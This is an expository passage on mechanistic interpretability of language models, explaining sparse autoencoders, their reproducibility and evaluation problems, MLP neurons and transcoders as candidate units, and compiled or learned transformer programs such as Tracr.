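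Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on millions of activation vectors collected from one place in a model, without changing the model. The SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary, which usually has more directions than the activations have coordinates. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a simple version for the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

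1. The *encoder* multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix *M*, which has one direction of length 1 in each row, and adds a bias *b*.
2. A *nonlinearity*, here ReLU, sets negative results to zero. This gives the strengths *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*).
3. The *decoder* multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up, giving *x*′ = *M*ᵀ*c*.
4. During training, the *loss* is |*x* − *x*′|² + *α* Σ |*c*ᵢ|. Its two terms penalise errors in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active entries.

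In the earlier example with three features in two coordinates, French has the direction (1, 0), computer code (−0.5, 0.87) and legal text (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions and its biases are zero.

| Features present | Activation | After the encoder | After ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
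| code and legal | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the SAE identifies it and rebuilds the activation exactly. No pair of axes could do this for all three features using a single active value each. When two features are present, the SAE identifies both, but at half strength. When all three are present, it rebuilds the activation exactly but misses every feature, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right features.

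The penalty on total strength pulls the dictionary toward the features. If the dictionary contained only the native axes and their opposites, a code text would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37, instead of the 1 it needs when an entry points along the code feature. The loss also doesn't depend on how the native axes are oriented. If we rotate every activation by *Q* and replace *M* with *MQ*ᵀ, the strengths and errors stay the same, so misalignment between the features and the native axes doesn't hinder an SAE.

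The penalty also makes active entries too weak. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − *c*)² + *αc* is lowest at *c* = 1 − *α*/2, so with *α* = 0.2 the SAE would give 0.9. Later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of eight sizes on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. One SAE had 24,576 entries and used about 43 of them on average to describe each list of 768 numbers. Researchers often call these entries "features", but whether each one corresponds to a feature of the model is disputed.

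### Comparing coordinates with dictionary entries

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE entries with the alternatives on small models from the Pythia family. The dictionary for Pythia-70M, whose stream has 512 coordinates, had 1,024 entries. They scored 150 directions of each kind in each layer with an automated procedure developed at OpenAI.

1. Measure the activation along the direction on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each.
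2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and ask what the direction responds to.
3. Give this description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Use the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score.

The coordinates scored no better than random directions. ICA did best among the alternatives to the SAE. The SAE's entries scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in layer 5, the last layer.

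The result for coordinates may not conflict with the small advantage over random axes that de Varda and colleagues measured, because such an advantage could easily disappear in a noisy score with only 150 directions per group. Cunningham and colleagues also set the negative values of coordinates and random directions to zero before scoring, so they ignored whatever a coordinate represents when it is negative.

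They checked two other explanations for the SAE's lead. Each SAE entry is active on only a few inputs, which might make it easier to describe. But when they limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per input, sparsity explained only a small part of the difference. They also scored all directions on random fragments alone. Every score fell, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

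Even SAEs with fewer entries than the residual stream has coordinates scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Much of the improvement in scores must therefore come from better directions rather than more of them. Larger dictionaries help mainly by capturing more of the information in the activations.

In one example, SAE entry 556 was active almost exclusively on apostrophes. The coordinate that responded most clearly to apostrophes, number 21, was also active on many other tokens, especially at middle and low values. It was only the tenth most important coordinate for entry 556, and none of the nine above it had apostrophes among the tokens where its values were highest. So the model has a direction for apostrophes that is spread across many coordinates.

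The scores were modest. The first five entries in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The dictionary also lost information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

### A dictionary for MLP neurons

The best-known early study of SAEs, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), concerns MLP activations, so it bears on coordinates only indirectly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 entries closely.

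They argue that a typical entry is interpretable, and that several are specific causal units with no corresponding neuron. Misalignment is a less plausible explanation for polysemantic MLP neurons than for polysemantic coordinates, so a dictionary that improves on neurons is better evidence for superposition than one that improves on coordinates.

Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful algorithms because finding the sparsest description of an activation is computationally hard in general, and because a strong enough method might extract features that the model itself cannot detect. An SAE's encoder does roughly what an MLP layer does, with one matrix and one nonlinearity, so the next MLP could probably detect whatever the encoder can. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description.

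### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random initial weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. An entry counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

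With 32,768 entries on one MLP in Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. With 131,072 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. The share of entries found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine, about 35% of an SAE's entries still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on total activation strength overlapped more than TopK ones.

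An entry can have a clear meaning even if a second training run would not find it. One entry without a partner responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The entry assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the entries that fail to recur matter much. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these dictionaries were smaller, the activations came from a different place, and only the decoder directions had to match.

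Most entries recurred either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to make up for this difference in frequency, but removing the unstable entries still harmed the model's predictions much less. The predictions therefore depend mostly on the entries that recur.

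The unstable entries also weren't pure noise, since together they covered a similar part of activation space in every run. But each run divided that part differently, so the dictionary has the same problem of arbitrary axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, where SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features in it. On GPT-2, though, the shared region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the stream's, so the agreement between runs is less specific than "subspace" may suggest.

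Better training can reduce the problem. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported an average correlation of 0.80 between the matched entries of TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports that changing the training procedure made dictionaries more similar. It attributes another method's apparent stability to starting every run from the same initial weights. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that agreement rates below 50% are common, and recommends reporting stability together with the reconstruction error.

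### No natural dictionary size

A dictionary's size also affects what its entries stand for. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that *split* in a larger SAE into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In a related problem called *absorption*, if an SAE has entries for "starts with the letter L" and for "lion", the general entry may fail to activate on "lion". The general entry's description would then look right but have exceptions that nobody could predict from it.

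Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete set of entries that can't be divided further. They added single entries from an SAE with 1,536 entries to one with 768. The error usually grew when the added entry resembled an existing one, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. It usually fell when the added entry was unlike any already there. The larger SAE had 657 of these new entries, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

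To test whether large dictionaries contain basic units, researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The second SAE described each direction as a combination of about four more general ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These descriptions were approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions, but they were informative enough for a language model to pick the right direction out of five in 73% of cases.

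Large SAEs may learn such combinations because they lower the penalty. Suppose every picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, and the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, each with strength 1. Six entries, three for colour and three for shape, can describe all nine kinds of picture, with two active at a time and a total strength of 2. If the SAE instead has nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", each picture needs only one entry, with a strength of 1.41. An SAE with enough room would reduce its loss by replacing the separate entries for blue and square with combined ones.

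Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of basic features. They argue that if such features exist, small dictionaries should contain the most common ones, larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones, and general features that disappear through splitting should eventually return. They tested these predictions with SAEs of up to 131,072 entries.

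- About 70% of the entries in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. For PCA, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- For word prefixes, places and biological species, the largest two sizes were best at recovering general and specific features together. In some cases, a general feature became harder to find at a medium size and then returned.

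Their theory assumes that features combine with many different relative strengths, and the example with coloured shapes does not meet this assumption. A single "blue square" direction works there only because blue and square always have equal strength. If the two strengths varied independently, the SAE would need both directions again. The theory also requires the right number of active entries. Their evidence comes from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, whereas Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 and Gemma 2. It is an open question whether the same recovery occurs in the residual stream of a text-generating model.

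### Random models and random dictionaries

Automated scores would be more convincing if they were low for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They generated a description for each entry, then had a language model use the description to judge whether marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry.

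In the largest models, entries from random copies scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise. Random copies probably score well because language itself is sparse. A random network still gives the word "serendipitous" much the same activation each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn an entry for it, and a description such as "the word 'serendipitous'" predicts very well when that entry is active. Such an entry may be perfectly selective without reflecting anything the model learned.

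Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated an entry, and this did separate trained models from random ones. The variety increased from layer to layer in trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random ones. The gap in scores was also clearer for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had been able to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by their scores. The early studies used small models, so this objection is weaker for them than for later work on large ones.

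In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They worked with the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 entries each. They froze the decoder directions at their random initial values in one baseline and froze the encoder in another. In a third, "soft" baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

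| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the soft version is far from random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so an entry that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the feature. The fully fixed versions did worse on several measures. With a fixed decoder, for example, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance. But they did well enough to show that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that fit a concept by luck.

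Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. They found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general.

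### Does an SAE entry stand for one concept?

The best dictionary entries are clearly more selective than coordinates. The apostrophe entry has no counterpart in the native basis, and no study has found a coordinate of the residual stream that responds to one ordinary concept over its whole range. But a high automated score shows only that a short description predicts an entry's activity on the sampled text. The sample may omit much of what activates the entry, so the score doesn't establish that the entry responds to one concept over its whole range.

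Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, tested each description on 50 texts that activated the entry and 50 that did not. A balanced test like this can make a description of a rare entry look more accurate than it would be on ordinary texts, and the same problem arises for rare features read from one coordinate. If an entry is active in 1% of ordinary texts, a description that classifies 90% of each group correctly would be right only about 8% of the time when it predicts that the entry is active. The description could still be useful, but "this entry is active on medical texts" would be a poor account of an entry that was inactive on most medical texts.

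A newer test, feature sensitivity, directly checks whether an entry stays active on other texts with a similar meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) applies it to TopK SAEs. These are particularly vulnerable because an entry that is barely among the *k* largest on one text can drop out after a slight change of wording, even though the concept is still present.

The causal claim is harder to establish, and the usual benchmark doesn't test it for single dictionary entries. The causal editing test of Korznikov and colleagues checks whether edits can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The procedure learns which entries to copy from a text about Tokyo, and it may choose many. Success shows that some group of entries carries information about the country, much as groups of coordinates carried concepts in the sign experiments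 of Nalagatla and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues tested single dictionary entries. Removing the apostrophe entry lowered the next-token score of "s" more than that of any other token, which makes sense for text such as "let's". It also lowered the scores of about 12,000 other tokens, most of them only slightly. Some side effects are unavoidable in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, because its directions can't all be perpendicular. Editing an SAE entry can therefore come close to changing only one concept, but if the model is in superposition, even a perfect dictionary would leave some side effects.

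## Are MLP neurons better candidates than residual coordinates?

A learned dictionary gives clearer units than the residual stream's coordinates, but researchers have to train it separately, and it loses some of the information in the activations. MLP neurons avoid both problems because they are already part of the model. The model also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, which it does not do to residual coordinates. Recent studies have found that small sets of neurons can control some behaviours about as well as small sets of dictionary entries, although many of these neurons still respond to several things.

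### Why neurons can't be rotated

Rotating the residual stream does no harm because every matrix that reads the stream can undo the rotation. Suppose we take an MLP with two ReLU units, rotate the units' inputs by 45 degrees, and rotate their outputs back.

| Inputs | Normal result | Rotated inputs | After ReLU | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
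| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2.83) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last two inputs now give the same result, so no later matrix can recover the difference between them. The only changes of axes before a ReLU that a later matrix can undo for every input are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

This gives features a reason to line up with neurons. If two features share a neuron, the nonlinear function acts on their sum, so neither can cross the threshold independently of the other. This doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron, though, since every ReLU unit in some of the toy networks responded to four features. (Some activation functions, such as SoLU, are meant to encourage a cleaner alignment.)

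The nonlinearity may also make the same neurons recur in different models. De Varda and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that networks trained on the same hard task should converge on similar solutions, down to single units if the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses a version of the symmetry argument to show why this convergence of single units doesn't extend to the residual stream, where two idealised networks can match exactly without sharing any individual coordinates.

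### Searching for single neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched MLP neurons for units that detect a concept because of this difference. They saw no reason to expect features of the residual stream to be concentrated in a few coordinates, apart from possible quirks of the optimizer. They trained sparse probes for over 100 properties of text on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

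"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to one kind of text, such as French or Go code. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting that kind of text and hardly affected its other predictions. Zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the largest model.

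Neurons in the early layers were much less selective. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security". Many of these neurons seemed almost perfect at distinguishing the full term from texts that contained only one of its two words. On a broader sample of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

A model can still detect a phrase by combining such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have the value 1 on "social security" and on many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. This works especially well for two-word phrases because only one such phrase can end at any given token, so they never interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues found that in one layer of a real model, the sum of three polysemantic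 neurons almost perfectly separated "social security" from all other word pairs they observed.

They also compared neurons with random directions, a control that many studies of coordinates lack. The best 50 neurons in a layer detected the compound terms better than the best 50 random combinations of neurons. The neuron axes are therefore special even in layers where most neurons are polysemantic.

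Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the French neuron is monosemantic, which would have required deciding what counts as French and searching billions of tokens to rule out rare features. Another neuron shows that a neuron can detect one feature accurately and still respond to others. It distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random tokens with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings.

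### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

A more recent approach is to count the units a model needs for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The parents", for example, it should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences, other words separate the noun from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

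They measured performance as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. A *circuit* here is a set of units that might be responsible for this difference. To test a circuit, they replaced the values of some units with their averages over a dataset and let the model compute everything else as usual. This gives four values of the score difference:

- *m*(model), with no changes;
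- *m*(none), with every unit averaged;
- *m*(circuit), with only the circuit's units left intact;
- *m*(rest), with only the circuit's units averaged.

They then calculated

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(none)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every unit averaged. If it is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. If it is 1.4 with only the circuit averaged, the completeness is 0.1.

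To choose the units, Arora and colleagues compared each sentence with a counterpart whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". They multiplied the change in each unit's value by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the score difference, then selected the units with the highest products. They used 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

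The first estimates of the effects used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. With this method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP outputs. Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results.

An MLP's output is its list of neuron values multiplied by a matrix, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. Each entry of the output lies along one of the residual stream's native axes. The information is apparently much less concentrated on those axes than in the neurons, even though each layer has only 4,096 axes, compared with 14,336 neurons.

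Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers when it computes the gradient. The tests still used the unmodified model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and did about as well as SAE entries. The model has around 460,000 neurons at each token position. Its attention heads worked normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

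They also built circuits from the residual stream's own coordinates, and RelP made these more faithful too. But in a version of the task where the selection method was given each sentence without its counterpart, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the other kinds of unit. Part of the stream's disadvantage may come from how units are counted. The stream is a running total, so a value written in an early layer stays there until a late layer reads it, and a circuit has to include that coordinate again in every layer in between, up to 32 times in this model. MLP outputs aren't counted repeatedly in this way, so the hundredfold difference is better evidence against the native axes.

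### Sparse circuits with mixed neurons

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects and to chess notation. None of the test sentences contains chess notation, so in this experiment the neuron would respond only to plural subjects. Monosemantic neurons don't guarantee a small circuit, because a behaviour could depend on thousands of them.

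The subject-verb agreement circuit contains some neurons that respond to a single concept and others that respond to unrelated ones. Arora and colleagues inspected the most important neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" and found one with positive values on plural nouns in several languages. Another had negative values on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positive values on forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A third was positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

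They also found causal evidence for a single neuron. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's usual value by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore has a specific effect on these questions. But the fourth claim about a coordinate also requires that nothing else changes, and they tracked only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question.

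### Transcoders find many of the same units

Researchers often replace MLP neurons with the entries of a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each entry has an encoder direction, which it reads from the MLP's input, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the predicted output. If neurons were poor units, we might expect these entries to look nothing like neurons.

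Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many entries are nearly copies of neurons. Comparing the two takes an extra step because a neuron in a recent model reads two weighted sums, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*. When *g* is large and positive, the neuron's value is close to their product, which we can write as

*gu* = ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²)/4.

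A neuron's value is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of its two reading directions, and strongly negative when the input lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. The two signs can represent different things, as in the agreement circuit.

They call a transcoder entry a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the entries but were active far more often than the others. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of the entries rose from 5.9% at 1 billion parameters to 37.1% at 27 billion, while their share of all activity rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers,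 which fits the mixed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found there.

Many of the features that recur across training runs are also neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 entries that differed only in their random seed, about 9,800 entries had a match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the size to a million entries raised the number of matches only to about 22,000, which is close to the number of units in the model's MLP (20,480, counting each sign separately).

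Another test measured how well the transcoder predicts the effects of small changes in the MLP's input. Its cosine similarity to the real MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value. All the other entries together reached only about 0.05, though they did help reconstruct the output.

### Strong and weak activations

How interpretable a neuron looks depends on which of its activations researchers examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored units by how easily the texts that activate them can be distinguished. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder entries. When they sampled the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder entries' scores. A neuron's weaker activations formed several clusters, each coherent on its own.

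So a neuron can have the same problem as coordinate 221 in BERT, which looked meaningful to anyone who saw only its top examples, even though the neuron's axis is privileged. A researcher could claim that the neuron represents one concept only at high activations. This restricted claim can still be useful, especially if they produce most of the neuron's effect.

Transcoders did better than neurons on specific pairs of words. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron and the transcoder entry that best detected it. The chosen neurons detected their pairs well, with an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder entry was active on the right pair in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a unit responds mainly to the concept it detects. The same problem affects the sign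 patterns of coordinates.

Gemma 4 26B A4B, a large model with many more neurons, did better, and its neurons matched the word pairs in 20.1% of cases. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its MLPs.

Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. A prompt about the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder had entries that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic, but they are unsure whether the model represents the additional concepts that transcoders find.

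### Neurons that work in groups

The studies so far mostly started from concepts or tasks that researchers had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without specifying what the groups should do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prediction. They then grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often.

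One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, to measure how much the predictions changed.

| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| keep only the six and four generally active neurons | 0.053 |
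| keep only the four generally active neurons | 3.15 |

The six neurons, out of 86,016 in these layers, are therefore both necessary and almost sufficient for this task as a group. But in a follow-up test, any five of them preserved the prediction almost perfectly, so no single one is necessary. The unit for this behaviour is the group, even though all its members are native neurons. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

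On another 10 million prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the predictions, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The groups are also only partial explanations, since each accounts for what certain layers contribute, not for the whole prediction. Shilov and colleagues don't treat the percentage as an upper limit, because their method examines only the last token of each prompt and could have missed many groups.

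### Do coordinates inherit meaning from neurons?

None of this by itself makes residual coordinates meaningful, because the symmetry argument still applies to them. The models are also fairly large, with Llama 3.1 8B having more than 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Size may matter, since the share of neuron features grew with model size in the Gemma 3 family. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which had only 512 neurons, a learned dictionary gave much clearer units than the neurons did.

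Neurons might still explain why native coordinates have a slight advantage over random axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate can inherit the tuning of the few neurons that supply most of its input. If similar neurons form in different models, similar coordinates would too. Adam could contribute because it adjusts each weight from a neuron to a coordinate separately. De Varda and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and their Mamba models showed a similar advantage without separate MLP blocks, so the explanation would have to include other nonlinear units.

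The writing weights would have to be very concentrated for this to work in general. Suppose the 3,072 neurons in one block of GPT-2 small vary independently and by equal amounts. If one neuron's weight into a coordinate is 20 times as large as each of the others, its correlation with what the block adds to that coordinate is

20 / √(20² + 3,071) ≈ 0.34.

If we count the neurons of all twelve blocks, the correlation falls to 0.10, even without the embeddings and attention. But real neurons are not equally active, so one neuron could dominate a coordinate on the few inputs that activate it strongly. The massive activations that one MLP neuron produces in LLaMA-3.2-1B are an extreme example.

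The agreement circuits suggest that such inheritance is limited. Replacing neurons with the entries of the MLPs' outputs made the circuits 100 times larger, but the increase should have been slight if most coordinates received their input from only a few neurons. This evidence comes from one task, though, and a few coordinates could still follow particular neurons closely. Researchers could test this by measuring how concentrated each coordinate's writing weights are, then checking whether the coordinates with the most concentrated weights are also the ones that recur across models.

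## Can a transformer be made so that its coordinates stand for single concepts?

In an ordinary transformer, so many neurons write to each coordinate that most coordinates probably can't get a clear meaning from any one neuron. Researchers can avoid this by setting the weights directly, restricting which weights training can produce, or discouraging mixed representations. All three approaches have produced transformers with readable coordinates, but only for narrow tasks or with a very large amount of computation.

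### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), takes a program and calculates the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. Each variable in the program has a part of the residual stream that nothing else uses in any layer. A numerical variable takes one coordinate. A categorical variable takes one coordinate for each possible value, and only the coordinate for the current value is 1.

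One of their example programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model has 14 coordinates. Twelve describe the input (which token it is, its position, and a constant 1), and the other two represent the variables *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. On the input "xacx", the model works as follows.

1. The embedding sets the coordinates for each token's identity and position.
2. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP checks whether the token is "x" and writes 1 or 0 to *is_x*.
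3. In the second attention layer, each position averages *is_x* over itself and all earlier positions, then writes the result to *frac_prevs*.
4. The second MLP does nothing, and the model's output is the value of *frac_prevs*.

| Coordinate | start marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token is "x" (input) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *is_x* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *frac_prevs* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

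In a transformer compiled with Tracr, every coordinate has exactly one meaning, which we know without any experiments, but somebody has to write the program first. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone ever to compile a full language model this way. They built Tracr mainly to test interpretability methods on models whose workings are known, and they warn that a method could pass such a test just because the features lie on the coordinate axes.

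### What compression does to the coordinates

Reserving coordinates for every variable requires many dimensions, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress their models. They kept all other weights fixed and trained a single matrix that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions whenever the model writes to it and expands it whenever the model reads from it. They trained the compressed model to match both the original's output and its results at each layer.

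The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. When compressed to 8, it mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables that matter for the task ("token is x", *is_x* and *frac_prevs*), although the first two, which carry nearly the same information, overlapped. It dropped the coordinates for "a", "b" and "c", which it doesn't need, and stored the token positions in directions that are not orthogonal. We would expect this from the toy models of superposition, since only one position is active at a time. As in those models, a variable with its own dimension need not lie on a single coordinate.

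Compression can also change what the model represents. A second program sorts numbers by calculating each number's target position. The compiled model has a separate coordinate for each possible target position, but the compressed model appears to store the position as a single number. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, even though the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8. So a little training made the compiler's labels unreliable.

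### Learning a program from data

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps Tracr's separate variables but finds the program through training. Each attention head in its models reads only one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, rather than a weighted mixture of several. The head writes its result to a new block of coordinates, so it never overwrites or adds to an existing variable.

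The head also learns a table that maps each query value to one key value, and it attends only to the nearest position with that key value. Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so during training the model keeps a probability for each option and uses random samples that gradually approach definite choices. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable options and convert the resulting model into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

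In their simplest task, the input alternates between letters and numbers, and at each repeated letter the model must recall the number that followed it earlier. After "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A model with two layers and one head per layer solved this perfectly. Its stream has 40 coordinates, with ten for the token, ten for the position and ten for each head's output. The first head copies each token to the next position. At the final "a", the second head attends to the position whose previous token was "a" and copies the "1" from there.

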